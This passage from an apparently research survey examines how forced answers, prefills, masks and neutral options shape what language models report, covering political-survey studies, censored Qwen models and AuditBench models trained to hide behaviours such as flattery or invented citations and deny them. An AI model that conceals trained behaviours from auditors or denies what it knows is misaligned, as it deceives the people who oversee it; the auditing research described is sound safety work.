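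A report that the model favours the ban by 60% to 40% would describe the masked output correctly, but it would omit that nine in ten of the model's unmasked replies are "It depends". A model that answered "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% without a mask would get the same report. If a new wording moved two percentage points from "yes" to "no" in the unmasked output, the majority would reverse, even though the share of "It depends" replies would stay the same. With open weights, a researcher can measure α and publish it next to the result.

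Language models often give neutral answers when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses, depending on the model.

### First tokens and written answers

In early work on opinions, researchers often read a model's answer from its first token, as in the multiple-choice tests described earlier. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option letter chosen this way with the answer the model went on to write, using 414 survey questions about public issues. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explain part of the gap, because a model that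 is about to decline still gives one of the letters a higher probability than the others.

The prompt could also supply the answer. One version illustrated the format with a made-up question and the line "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B's first token then favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

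On factual questions, where a prefilled stem can correct much of this problem, scoring models by their first token made them look less knowledgeable than they were. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on MMLU when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens.

Newer results suggest that the first token is a worse source of opinions than masking. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict how a described person would vote or answer a survey. They collected the predictions in eight ways and varied whether the prompt listed the options in full or by letter, and in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well a model's answers agreed across these prompt variations for five of the methods, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

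| How the answer was obtained | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely option at the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same, after the prefill "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| First token, with a mask | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Whole option in JSON, with a mask | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, which the model then classified | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Choosing a whole option under a mask was nearly as stable as answering freely, and it matched real people's answers best on three of the four surveys. But the models were predicting other people's opinions, so these figures don't show that a mask reveals a model's own opinions.

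### Political surveys

Many studies of political opinions in language models use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

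When the researchers left out such prompts, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions they tested never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one 75.8% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that only six were refusals, while 63 answered the question by arguing for both sides, which the test couldn't score.

Adding pressure to the prompt, such as a warning that the researcher would lose their job, hardly affected the GPT-4 models. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 complied, but their answers changed across ten near-identical wordings of the question. Mistral's answers were inconsistent on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5's on 23.

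Röttger and colleagues then asked these two models for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. Mistral mostly agreed with 23 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 19. Neither model shifted the other way on any statement. This one-way shift looks more like an effect of the format than of political views. Since both formats demanded a stance, the comparison doesn't show what the models would have written if they had been free to stay neutral.

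If a model takes sides only when forced, the side it picks shows how it behaves under that particular kind of pressure, which matters if an app for voters applies the same pressure. Röttger and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that the choice shows nothing about the model. But it doesn't support a claim about the model's politics in general, and they themselves recommend making only local claims, such as one about behavior under this pressure.

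Some apparent opinions come from the layout of the test. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model that always picks the first option would score 0.0 on the economic axis and 4.36 towards "authoritarian" on the social axis. Averaging over different orders of the options removes this effect. After this correction, the smallest model in the study got exactly the score expected of a model that ignores the content of the statements.

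Changing the order of the options doesn't catch every habit. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes a test in which models chose among four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, listed in changing orders. Grok 3 picked whichever came first in all 50 replies. A Cohere Command model picked RV in 47 of 48, wherever it appeared in the list, which is a very consistent preference for a label that means nothing.

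It is therefore uncertain how much of the left-wing lean that many studies report comes from the models themselves. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave a model unfinished sentences on political topics, and the model tended to list several perspectives. The paper suggests that the lean may be an artefact of forced choice. This is still a hypothesis, because a model that lists several perspectives when it can may still have a real lean that appears when it has to pick one.

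### Letting the model decline

A direct way to test a forced preference is to add a neutral option and see whether the model still shows it. Mazeika and colleagues reported that a model valued lives in some countries more than in others, based on choices such as whether to save ten people in the United States or ten in Nigeria. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, could not replicate the finding when the model could express indifference. They also found that reversing a survey's answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

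Other preferences remain when the model is allowed not to choose. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of source and asked which version was right. When the models could also answer "Can't be answered", 11 of them still ranked the sources in the same order. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when models had a neutral option but didn't use it, their answers closely resembled the forced ones.

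Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model in two ways, first by asking it to compare them directly and then by making it choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When both methods forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. When the model could answer the direct comparisons neutrally, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing was therefore useful in the dilemmas, where the choices contained information about the model's priorities. In the direct comparisons, it made the model report weak or invented preferences, which hid this information.

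When the dilemmas also offered neutral answers, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models. So few decisive choices remained that the second ranking was mostly noise, which means the drop doesn't prove that these models had no priorities.

A neutral option is only a partial safeguard, because models don't always choose it when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), some problems had no valid solution among the options. GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" on 61% of these problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3%. Neither model chose it when a solution existed.

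Researchers can also give the choice a consequence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they picked. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Random picks wouldn't become more coherent with capability, so these forced choices probably reflect something stable about the models, though it could be a habit from training rather than anything like a wish.

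### Facts that a model was trained to hide

Researchers can check whether a forced answer is true when the question is about a fact, but not when it asks for an opinion. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often answer these questions falsely but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain correct information that is usually missing from their answers.

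The researchers compared several ways of getting the truth:

- The system prompt for the larger model told it to be completely honest and never withhold facts.
- The prefill turned the question into the start of a statement, such as "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees".
- For completion without a chat template, the model continued a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" evades the question. The document then promises a more objective reply and breaks off after "Unbiased AI:".
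- The few-shot prompt contained 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers that the same model had written.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to admit to dishonesty in conversations on other subjects.
- The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between instructions to be accurate and instructions to be inaccurate.

Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and checked the reply against a list of facts. A reply counts as containing a falsehood if it contradicts at least one of those facts.

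| Method | Qwen3-32B, honesty | Replies with a falsehood (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty | Replies with a falsehood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 36.6 | 17.2 | 45.4 |
| System prompt | 52.3 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 36.2 |
| Prefill | 53.4 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 48.3 |
| No chat template | 62.9 | 16.9 | 34.8 | 29.4 |
| Few-shot examples | 66.1 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9 | 40.2 | 37.0 |
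| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 46.4 |

On the larger model, a plain request for honesty scored about as well as the prefill, although the prefilled replies contained fewer falsehoods. Steering did better than both. Prompting usually beats simple steering vectors when the target is a topic, but the result may differ here because the developers had trained the model to resist this kind of request. On the smaller model, the system prompt raised the refusal rate from 17.6% to 35.4%, which accounts for much of the drop in falsehoods. That model also kept reasoning after the researchers had closed its thinking block, which puts the prefill at a disadvantage.

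None of the methods gave the model information about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten replies to each question, the smaller model got 26.5% of the listed facts right without an intervention and 73.2% after honesty fine-tuning. In a separate test supporting this, Qwen3-32B judged its own earlier replies as if another model had written them, and distinguished truthful from untruthful ones with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship, reached 91.8%.

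Filling the context with random chat instead of truthful answers also raised the honesty score noticeably, so the methods with "honesty" in their name may not work by making the model more honest. The long context probably weakens the censorship, whatever it contains.

No method removed all the falsehoods, and the best one for Qwen3-32B still left them in 16.9% of replies. Scoring errors may explain a small part of these, since GPT-4.1 mini, the source of the reference facts, contradicted them in 3.9% of its own replies. A forced answer can therefore still be false, and someone without the list of facts would have no easy way to tell the 29% of prefilled replies that contain a falsehood from the rest.

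The two strongest methods that need no access to activations also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 15.3 without an intervention, 76.9 with few-shot examples and 82.6 without the chat template. For Qwen3.5-397B, the scores were 27.1, 50.5 and 75.6.

### Secrets that researchers planted

The list of facts for the censored models came from another language model. Researchers can be surer of the truth if they train the secret into a model themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds of model that use a secret but deny knowing it. One gives hints about a word it keeps secret, such as "gold". Another follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a way of encoding text. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret from the replies.

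Prefills such as "My secret is:" led to success rates above 90% for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. They worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language helped, so a failed prefill is poor evidence that a model has no secret.

A successful forced answer should be compared with the answer from a model that doesn't have the secret, because any model will name something after "My secret is:". Cywiński and colleagues made this comparison for methods that read a model's activations, repeating the extraction on the original model without the secret. The information from the original model didn't help in guessing the secret, except with the Base64 instruction, which that model could already partly decode. Prefills need the same control, which is easy to run on open-weight models.

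In these experiments, the guesser knew what kind of secret to look for. *AuditBench* sets a harder task. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and makes ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

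With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it write prefills made no difference, partly because it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. The success rate was 51.6% with an assisted tool, in which another model wrote 20 or 100 combinations of prompt and prefill and returned all the continuations. With similar assistance for text completion outside the chat template, it was 58.0%. The assisted tools also gave the investigator far more replies to read, so forcing may not explain the whole increase.

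Honesty steering lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. The way the vector was built may explain why. Its contrasting examples came from earlier work by Rowan Wang and colleagues. Casademunt and colleagues reproduce a pair from the same source in which the "honest" answer confesses to a harmful purpose and the "dishonest" one denies having any. A vector made from such pairs may make the model more likely to confess, even to faults it doesn't have.

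*AuditBench* also tests vectors that imitate prefills. Each is the mean activation at the end of a prefill that tends to draw out a confession, minus the mean activation for the same questions at the end of a harmless prefill, such as "I'd be happy to help with that". The aim is to put the model in the state the confessional prefill would produce, without using the prefill. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that good vectors come from just before a behaviour. On the models that were easiest to investigate, this vector beat chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models with the strongest training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations did slightly worse than chat alone on average. Prefilling also lost most of its advantage on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

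### When a forced answer is evidence

The value of a forced answer as evidence depends on how likely the same answer would be from a model without the knowledge or opinion in question. One can write this as a ratio:

R = P(answer | forced, has it) / P(answer | forced, doesn't have it)

If R is 1, we learn nothing from the answer. Suppose a model trained on the fact that the user is female answers "female" after a prefill 90% of the time, and an untrained model does so 50% of the time. R is then 90/50, or 1.8, which is weak evidence. If the secret is an instruction to reply in Polish, and the trained model names it 90% of the time but an untrained model would do so only 1% of the time, R is 90. In the example about cars, if a model with no leaning would answer "yes" half the time, a single forced "yes" from a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time has an R of 1.2.

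Asking the question again in other words can strengthen weak evidence. Five independent answers, each with an R of 1.8, would have a combined R of about 19. But answers from one model are rarely independent, and a habit can repeat as reliably as an opinion, as the label RV did. So the new wordings must change whatever else might produce the answer. Reversing the options tests for a preference for the first one, and negating the statement tests for a habit of agreeing. A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation has no clear opinion on it.

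The forced text must not supply the answer either. A prefill such as "My secret word is gold" has an R of 1, because every model continues from it. Less obvious cases supply only part of the answer. One prefill that *AuditBench* uses to draw out confessions begins a private note about the need to hide what the model was really designed to do. That text already includes the claim that the model has a hidden purpose, so the continuation can't be evidence that one exists. It can still be evidence of what the purpose is, if the model names something specific that an ordinary model wouldn't. The prefill about Falun Gong detainees is safer, because it contains only what was already assumed in the question.

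Finally, the answer should be checkable without forcing. A fact can be checked against the public record, and a planted secret against the training data. For an opinion, the best available check is the model's behavior elsewhere, such as the choices it makes when it is free to decline. Knowledge is easier to establish than opinion because a model is unlikely to name the right dissident, date and charge by luck, whereas a model with no view will pick each of two options half the time.
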